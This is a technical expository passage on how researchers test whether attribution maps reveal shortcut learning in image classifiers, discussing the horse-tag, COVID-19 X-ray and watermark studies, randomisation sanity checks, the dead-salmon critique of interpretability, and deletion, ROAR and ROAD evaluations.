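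Another experiment in the same paper used a shortcut that was already in the data. Two text classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The messages contained headers and authors' names that revealed the group, and Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of these words from one classifier's training data. The classifier trained with the extra words was more accurate on held-out messages from the same source, at 94.0 per cent against 88.6, but less accurate on web pages about the two subjects, at 57.3 per cent against 69.0. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at picking the classifier trained on the cleaned data when they saw which words each had relied on, and the web-page results confirmed that it was the better choice.

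### A photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns in several areas of the picture and passes the summary to a linear formula. The two found horses almost equally well, with average precision (a score for ranking the right pictures first) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

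The maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had used the collection as a benchmark.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These intervention tests, which change one cue and observe the output, established the shortcut. The map was useful for choosing which of the many possible edits to try.

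The maps also suggested that the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture. An unedited photograph of a shipwreck on land showed a boat without the water, and the classifier labelled it an aeroplane. The network still used the outline of the wreck as evidence for a boat.

Thousands of maps are too many to check one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups those that highlight similar places. A person then examines the groups. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: the horse and rider, hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The tag formed two groups because the grouping depends on where the highlight falls, so a shortcut that appears in a different place each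 time would be harder to find this way.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled the margins of other pictures by repeating their border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these margins were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing how the software filled the margins strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding. This is the best evidence among the early cases that maps can lead people to a shortcut they did not suspect, although controlled detection studies are needed to measure how often that happens.

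### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the first sign of trouble was a drop in the networks' performance on radiographs from other hospitals, in Spain, rather than anything a map showed. One training set combined 408 radiographs of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 radiographs of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore separated the COVID-19 patients from the others perfectly.

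A drop like this can have other causes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tried simpler models, in case the large network had too much freedom to pick up accidental patterns, but the gap did not shrink. The published radiographs might also have shown more visible disease than the Spanish ones, which needed only a positive laboratory test to be labelled positive. Counting a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap either. Shortcuts remained the best explanation, but these checks did not show what the shortcuts were.

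DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were training radiographs of patients without COVID-19. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters for left and right, the edges of the image, the shoulders, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. These were candidates for features the classifier might be relying on.

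To test the effect of the letters, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, because pasting anything into an X-ray may disturb a network. In the pair they present, swapping the letters multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million, and only 4 of the 1,000 random swaps raised them more. In the positive image, it divided the odds by about 280, and no random swap lowered them more. Moving the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. The researchers did not run this kind of test on the diaphragm or the outline of the heart, so the evidence that the networks used them is weaker.

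The researchers also looked for shortcuts without using attribution maps. They trained another kind of network to redraw COVID-19-negative radiographs to look positive, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also changed the letters and the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the new class, so the changes included most of what they used.

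Testing a classifier on data from another hospital can miss its reliance on a wrong cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (back to front or front to back) at new hospitals. A model that used such a cue could therefore keep its accuracy there. They concluded that explanation methods are needed alongside outside testing.

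Poor results at another hospital don't prove that a model relies on a shortcut either. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published designs on radiographs from 25 British hospitals. The models did about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on patients from a Spanish hospital. In the British data, an image counted as positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before the image and 28 days after it, while in the Spanish data the test had to be within 24 hours of the image. That difference alone could lower a model's accuracy.

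An attribution map can only distribute credit over places in an image, so it has no obvious way to show that a network relies on the sharpness of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one type of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative cases in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, and neither in three collections that medical professionals put together. It shows which shortcuts a model could exploit, but not whether a particular model does.

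### Models that learn without labels

Unsupervised models learn patterns from unlabeled data, and developers often build classifiers on top of them. An improper cue can therefore enter a system before anyone has decided what it should classify. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanations from an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation to argue that such cues are widespread in these models.

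An earlier paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), reported the same for models that flag unusual images. Every model in the study got some answers right for the wrong reasons, and those reasons differed from model to model. Combining the models reduced the problem. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the maps with pixel-by-pixel outlines of the actual anomalies and counted highlights outside the outlines as evidence of a wrong reason. This count can be misleading if the maps are inaccurate. For example, a map might highlight a bright edge that the model does not use, which would be wrongly counted as evidence against the model.

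### One watermark, three ways of training

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether a highlighted watermark is evidence that a model has learned a shortcut. They made three versions of a collection of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a watermark, a translucent logo with text, over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random starting points for each of five data splits.

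Their measure of performance, the AUROC, is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

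The confounded networks had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell to 0.86 when the watermark was absent and to 0.79 when it was present but uninformative, because it then misled them about as often as it helped. The balanced networks did equally well on all three sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five attribution methods. For each map, they divided the average attribution of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A score of 1 means the two averages were equal, and a score of 2 means the area's average was twice the picture's. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned about cats and dogs, the scores should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others.

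These are the average scores for cat pictures with the watermark:

| Attribution method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε rule) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (αβ rule) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

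All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, and most strongly in the networks trained without it. On the copies without the watermark, the scores for the same area were between 0.99 and 1.24. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, gave the watermark a score of 1.79.

Whether a picture had the watermark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the scores (R²), depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative rather than balanced in training accounted for 2 or 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much a feature stands out in the picture, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes in which the shortcut was also conspicuous.

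A second experiment, on photographs of animals and vehicles, supports this. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures, so that lightness became a shortcut. The AUROC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer matched the class. But with every method except deconvolution, attribution to lightness rose in bright pictures and fell in dark ones, whether or not the networks had learned the shortcut.

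In the last variation, Clark and colleagues changed only the numbers that represent the colours, using 0 for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest instead of the reverse. The retrained networks performed almost exactly as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present.

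The formulas suggest a reason. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients tends to give larger attributions to pixels with larger numbers. The watermark brightened pixels, which raised their numbers under the normal code and lowered them under the reversed one. Some of what Clark and colleagues call salience is therefore the familiar baseline problem. DeGrave and colleagues avoided a fixed baseline of zero by averaging over real radiographs. That may have made their maps more informative, but the experiment with cats and dogs did not include their method.

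### Would signed maps or a second model help?

One objection is that Clark and colleagues hold the maps to the wrong standard. They ask whether a highlighted feature carries information about the class, but attribution methods measure a feature's effect on the model's output, which even an uninformative feature can have. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the pictures had one, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark did affect their output. The balanced networks may have used the watermark as a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the class but helps the model remove noise from another feature, for example by subtracting the watermark from the fur beneath it. In both cases, a map that highlights the watermark could be faithful to the model.

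To settle this, researchers would need to compare each map with the change in the network's output when they remove the watermark from that picture. Clark and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their experiment does not show that the maps are unfaithful. But it does show that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence for a developer checking whether the network relies on a shortcut.

A more specific weakness is that the published scores use absolute values. Suppose four watermark pixels have attributions to "dog" of +4, +3, +2 and +1 in a confounded network, and +4, −3, −2 and +1 in a balanced one. The absolute values add up to 10 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 10 in the first and 0 in the second. A watermark that predicts dogs should push the output towards "dog" fairly consistently, and there is no reason to expect this of an uninformative one. Signed totals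 might therefore separate the two kinds of network much better than the published scores do.

But they would do so by approximating an intervention test. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients is the same photograph without the watermark, completeness guarantees that the signed attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the two photographs. Running the network on both gives that difference directly, without a map.

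Comparing maps across models also helps more than the headline figure of 2 or 3 per cent suggests. That figure comes from an analysis that pools pictures with and without the watermark, and training made little difference to the scores of pictures without one. For watermarked pictures alone, the means and standard errors that Clark and colleagues publish imply a share of about 11 per cent for Integrated Gradients and about 20 per cent for the αβ rule. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen map from the confounded networks would score higher than one from the balanced networks about 7 times in 10 with Integrated Gradients and 3 times in 4 with the αβ rule. Guessing would be right half the time. Each published score is an average over five networks, so the comparison would probably be less reliable with maps from a single network.

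This works only with the right control model, a comparison model known to use the cue or known not to. A developer who compared the confounded network with one that had never seen the watermark would draw the wrong conclusion, because the network without the shortcut has the higher score. Training a balanced control model requires knowing about the watermark and having pictures in which it is uninformative. A developer who has those pictures can detect the shortcut without any map, because AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79 on them.

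Defenders of the maps can also question how far the result extends, because the networks had only three convolutional layers and were trained on 6,720 small pictures, and the watermark covered about 12 per cent of each picture that had it. In the horse study, the classifier that used the tag was not a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a neural network, and its maps did not highlight the tag, although they used the αβ rule with the same settings as Clark and colleagues. That network was larger and had first been trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, and the tag was only a small mark in a corner. The comparison does not reveal which difference mattered, but it shows that a visible mark need not dominate a map.

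Another defence is that the methods need better settings. Clark and colleagues used the defaults, but some researchers propose tuning the methods on pictures in which people have outlined the object. Clark and colleagues reply that such outlines are rarely available in practice, and that a method tuned to highlight what annotators expect may miss a cue they don't know about. Their reply is persuasive when the aim is to find shortcuts, since tuning for the expected object rewards maps that look plausible.

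The horse tag and the COVID-19 letters are still well-supported findings, because the edits confirmed them independently of the maps. The criticism is a bigger problem for reassuring maps, which often come with no such test. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions on scans often stand out from the surrounding tissue, as cancerous cells do on microscope slides. A map may therefore highlight a lesion because it is conspicuous, even if the network's diagnosis depends on something else.

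## Does the map depend on what the model learned?

In the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, an edge detector highlighted the watermark about as strongly as some attribution methods did. An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply. It uses no trained model, so its output cannot explain a model's decision, but it is a useful control. If an attribution map looks much like the edge detector's output, we cannot take its outline of the right object as evidence that it describes the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that edge detectors produced images strikingly similar to some attribution maps of a large photograph classifier. The researchers proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned.

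### Random weights and shuffled labels

For one test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output back towards the image. After each step they compared a new map of the same image with the original. Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, took 17 steps. By the last step nothing the network had learned was left, so a map that still looked like the original could not depend on that learning. Randomising a single layer and leaving the others as trained gave similar results.

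For the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second network of the same design until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. It could do this only by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. A method that gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels is insensitive to the link between images and labels. For example, if a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

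Both tests require a measure of how similar two maps are, and Adebayo and colleagues used four. Two are rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by attribution, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, spread and pattern of values patch by patch. The fourth measure compares the directions of edges.

The result of a randomisation test can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 afterwards. The absolute values are the same, so their rank correlation is 1, but the rank correlation of the signed values is 0.2.

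Adebayo and colleagues report that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps showed no change however many layers were random. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and for a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. With both methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were random, and the maps still scored as similar on measures that ignore signs. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A developer who saw only absolute values could therefore mistake the map of a partly random network for that of a trained one.

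A network trained on shuffled labels gave much the same result. Its guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still had positive attributions across most of the digit.

A programming error caused part of guided backpropagation's failure. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. With correct code, the maps still don't change when the last layer is random. That alone disqualifies the method, since the last layer turns the network's features into class scores. Sixt and colleagues also tested other methods that change the rules of the backward pass. The deconvolutional network and the common αβ versions of layer-wise relevance propagation failed too. Only DeepLIFT passed, which traces back the difference between the network's response to the image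 and its response to a reference input.

### Why some maps survive

Integrated Gradients always gives zero attribution to pixels equal to the baseline. With a black baseline, the shape of a handwritten digit on a black background therefore appears in the map even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient and found that the image's structure dominated the result.

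An untrained convolutional network can also produce a map that shows edges. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

Guided backpropagation goes further and roughly redraws the picture. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for convolutional networks with random weights. A tiny example shows how it happens. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0), and four filters with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a positive response to this patch, so the ReLU switches the other two off. Suppose the network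 has two copies of each filter, one that raises the class score with a weight of +1 and one that lowers it with a weight of −1. In the ordinary gradient the copies cancel, leaving (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the negative copies and adds up the rest:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0).

This is the patch itself, at twice the brightness. The same thing happens with a large number of random filters. Those that respond to a patch resemble it on average, and discarding the negative signals stops these filters from cancelling each other out. By contrast, the ordinary gradient of a random network is close to pure noise. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters, each 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error in the filter average below 0.1.

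This calculation does not depend on the class. Nie and colleagues also found that, in a trained VGG-16 network, the guided maps of a tabby cat were almost the same for the winning class and for other classes picked at random. The proof covers only random weights, so the result from the trained network is separate evidence.

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation lose information about which class is being explained in another way. They pass back only positive relevance, which each unit divides among its inputs. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40 per cent to the other. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on one unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the other.

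| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers the two explanations are nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, after enough such steps the later layers can change only the overall strength of the map. Software usually rescales maps before drawing them, which removes even that difference. In VGG-16, their maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.

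Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If the shares in the example were 1.5 and −0.5, the difference between the explanations would double at every layer. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that feature, its explanations converged too. But allowing some negative relevance is not always enough. Explanations still converged under the most commonly used αβ setting that includes it, and settings strong enough to avoid convergence gave noisy maps.

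The proof does not apply to guided backpropagation, which is not a chain of non-negative shares. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a theory that covers both kinds of rule under milder assumptions.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that these faults went unnoticed partly because the standard test pictures contain a single kind of object. In such pictures, even a map that ignores the class highlights the right object.

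### Is the test fair?

Pictures with one object also create a problem for the randomisation test. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may pick out the same shape, so its map can look similar even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should have different maps (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021).

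In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes also a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map looked like an untrained network's. Another task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The trained network's guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlighted both photographs. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the gradient.

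These results are compatible with the failure Sixt and colleagues found. Networks trained for different tasks can differ in their early layers, and guided maps respond to those differences. The failure appears when only the last layer changes. A guided map may therefore show roughly what a network has learned to detect without showing why it chose "cat" over "dog".

The choice of similarity measure matters more, because pure noise gets the best possible score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to one factor in the formula for SSIM:

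(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A low score counts as a pass, so a method that outputs random numbers passes easily. Gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success in the test may come from its noisiness, though we can't tell how much from the score.

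The measured similarity of the same maps can also depend on the measure used. In a check of an image classifier, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports greater similarity after randomisation with Pearson correlation, which uses the attribution values, than with a rank correlation.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output backwards. The partly randomised network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the intact early layers and g is the later layers with random weights. If φ does not respond to some feature of the image, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g does. A faithful map should therefore give that feature almost no relevance, both before and after randomisation. When they randomised all but the early layers of VGG-16, uniform areas such as a lake's surface or a stretch of grass had little relevance in both maps.

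Randomising one layer hardly changes how some networks behave. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its new class scores were often strongly correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should also change little in these cases.

Binder and several co-authors helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores badly on this test, so they have a stake in the dispute. But their point about noise follows from the formula and holds whether or not their method is good. They accept that a map ought to depend on the weights, but object to using these scores to rank methods. Their argument explains why a good map might stay partly the same, but not why it would stay identical when the last layer is random and the class scores have changed.

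Several fixes address these objections. Using pictures with more than one object deals with the problem Yona and Greenfeld raise. Comparing signed attributions helps where the sign carries meaning. Binder and colleagues cite a study in which Integrated Gradients passed once the comparison kept the signs. Sixt and colleagues start the backward pass from two unrelated random vectors at a late layer and measure how closely the results line up near the image, rather than comparing finished maps. If the results line up almost perfectly, nothing the later layers send back can change the pattern. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) was at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified rules they tested.

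*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two further versions of the test. One averages the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the effect of speckle. The other checks whether the map becomes more complex once all the weights are random, so it needs no similarity measure.

Recent studies differ in how much of this they take into account. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes a test that randomises ten layers and scores a method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Noise would also get the highest score on this test. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting model that has skip connections, compares its results with reference control conditions instead of relying on the raw numbers.

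### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance, as about one in twenty does at the usual threshold.

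*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Attribution maps that change little when the model's weights are randomized are one example. The paper collects others from across the field, including cases involving sparse autoencoders and methods that intervene on a network's internal parts.

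Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to find out what information the activations contain. Two of the three experiments examine BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT could separate positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the layers of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. Much of this information is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input, and it remains after they pass through random layers. The usual comparison with guessing therefore includes information that training did not produce.

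The proposed remedy is a significance test against explicit alternatives. A researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, computes it for the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on B alternative networks. If *k* of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. For an attribution method, the score could be the correlation between the attributions and the effects of changing those parts of the image.

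Comparing a model's map with maps from networks with random weights is a weak test. The map could differ clearly from all of them and still highlight a watermark only because the watermark is conspicuous. A stricter test is to compare it with maps from the cat and dog experiment's balanced networks, for which the watermark was uninformative.

More broadly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simple model of the network, fitted to answer certain questions about it. Researchers should state these questions, the kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They should then report how uncertain the result is, as a clinical trial does for a drug's effect.

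More data doesn't always remove the uncertainty. In an example from the paper, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that keeps only A and sets B to zero predicts every output correctly, and so does one that keeps only B and sets A to zero. The two are equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them, but an experimenter can test them by changing one unit directly. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, while the explanation with only A predicts 0. Until someone runs that experiment, an honest report would list the explanations that fit rather than only the one the method returned.

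The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. This seems right for attribution maps too. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a map to decide which part of a horse photograph to edit, then made the edit to test their hypothesis. A developer who offers the map itself as proof has no such test, and so needs the comparison.

### What passing and failing establish

If randomising the layer that chooses between classes does not change a method's map, the map cannot explain why the classifier chose one class over another. The test requires an image for which a correct map would have changed, such as a cat beside a dog. If a method fails on such an image, a sensible-looking map from it is no evidence that a classifier is right for the right reason.

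Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. A procedure could use the network's weights only to seed a random number generator, then draw the resulting numbers as a map. The same network and image would always give the same map, and any change to the weights would give a completely different one. This procedure would pass both tests, but its maps would not explain the network's decisions. Real methods can fall short in less obvious ways. The chest X-ray maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed a randomisation test but did not identify the classifier's errors.

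Researchers sometimes conclude more from passing the randomisation test than it can support. Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, trained a network to recognise 20 tree species in Bangladesh from photographs of their bark. They left the photographs uncropped and collected some species at particular sites, so they had good reason to worry that the network might recognise the surroundings. Their abstract reports that Grad-CAM, checked partly by randomising the weights, "confirms its decisions rest on bark structure rather than background". But Grad-CAM's map could change just as much under random weights if the network had learned to recognise the background, so the claim has to rest on the separate faithfulness checks they also ran.

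## Does removing the highlighted pixels prove they mattered?

Ali and colleagues' faithfulness checks on their tree-bark classifier included deletion and insertion tests. Both tests rest on the idea that if a map correctly identifies the pixels a classifier relies on, removing those pixels should lower the score faster than removing others. *RISE* (2018) turned this idea into two widely used measures.

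### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. Removing a pixel means replacing its value with a filler, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the image. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels that a good attribution map ranks highest should make the probability fall early.

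Suppose a model gives an image a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 as an experimenter removes the image a quarter at a time in the map's order. With straight lines between the points, the area is

(0.9/2 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05/2) / 4 = 0.32.

This number means little on its own, because it depends on the model, the image and the filler. The usual control is to remove pixels in random order. If that gives 0.9, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, the area is 0.49, so the map does better than chance on this image.

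An insertion test starts from an image made only of filler and restores the pixels with the highest attributions first. A larger area under the curve of the model's score is better. The test shows whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the model's prediction, while deletion shows whether they are necessary. With the same filler, insertion is equivalent to deleting the pixels with the lowest attributions first, since an image with only the highest-ranked quarter of its pixels restored is also an image with the other three quarters removed.

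Methods can rank differently on deletion and insertion. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence early on. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to a real image, whereas the paper's insertion test starts from a black one. This choice also favors the paper's own attribution method, which does best on deletion.

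### Images unlike any in training

Removing the highlighted pixels can lower the predicted probability because those pixels were evidence, or because the altered image is so unlike the training data that the model stops working properly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information about the class was still there, but the original network, trained on unaltered photographs, could not use it.

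A random control only partly solves the problem, because the two removal orders damage the image differently. A map that highlights one region leaves a solid blank patch in an otherwise normal picture, while random removal leaves speckles everywhere, so the difference between the two areas can come partly from the shape of the damage. A fairer control would remove a patch of the same size and shape from somewhere else, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared their swapped X-ray letters with random patches of the same size.

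### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the network was trained on images with pixels removed, low accuracy probably means that those pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks. The test takes a lot of computation, because their study needed 540 altered datasets and they repeated each training run five times.

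The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random order on three collections of photographs, and no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, the same three methods had appeared to work. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. Two of its variants did much better than random order. One squares the attributions from the noisy copies before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

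ROAR tests a retrained network, so these results don't show that the three methods describe the original network badly. The difference between the networks matters even in the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining. Their data had 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and they removed the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone, which they consider the right result.

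But the original model did use the uninformative features. All 16 shared a source of noise, and the model could use some features to subtract that noise from others. In a smaller version, x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ and x₃ are both pure noise, and the model computes

x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 = signal.

Setting x₂ to zero leaves half the noise in the output, so x₂ matters to the original model. A model retrained without x₂ can compute x₁ − x₃ and perform just as well. ROAR therefore measures how well a retrained model can do with the remaining inputs, rather than which inputs the original model used.

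ROAR has a serious limitation for someone looking for shortcuts, because it can give a bad score to a correct map. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies only on a hospital's token, although the lungs would predict the label just as well. A correct map highlights the token. ROAR removes the token from every image and trains a new network, which learns to use the lungs, so accuracy hardly falls and the map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every copy of the information is gone, so they test several levels of removal. But the level at which accuracy drops still doesn't show which copy the original classifier used.

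### Filling the gaps less visibly

Retraining also allows a network to learn from the pattern of removed pixels. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so the test blanks out a patch on the left of some images and on the right of others. The retrained network can then use the position of the patch to infer where the object was, and accuracy stays high even though the object is gone.

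Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained networks on masks that showed only which pixels a method would remove, not the picture itself. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy reached almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the full pictures.

Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the gaps harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't identify the filled areas by their exact averages.

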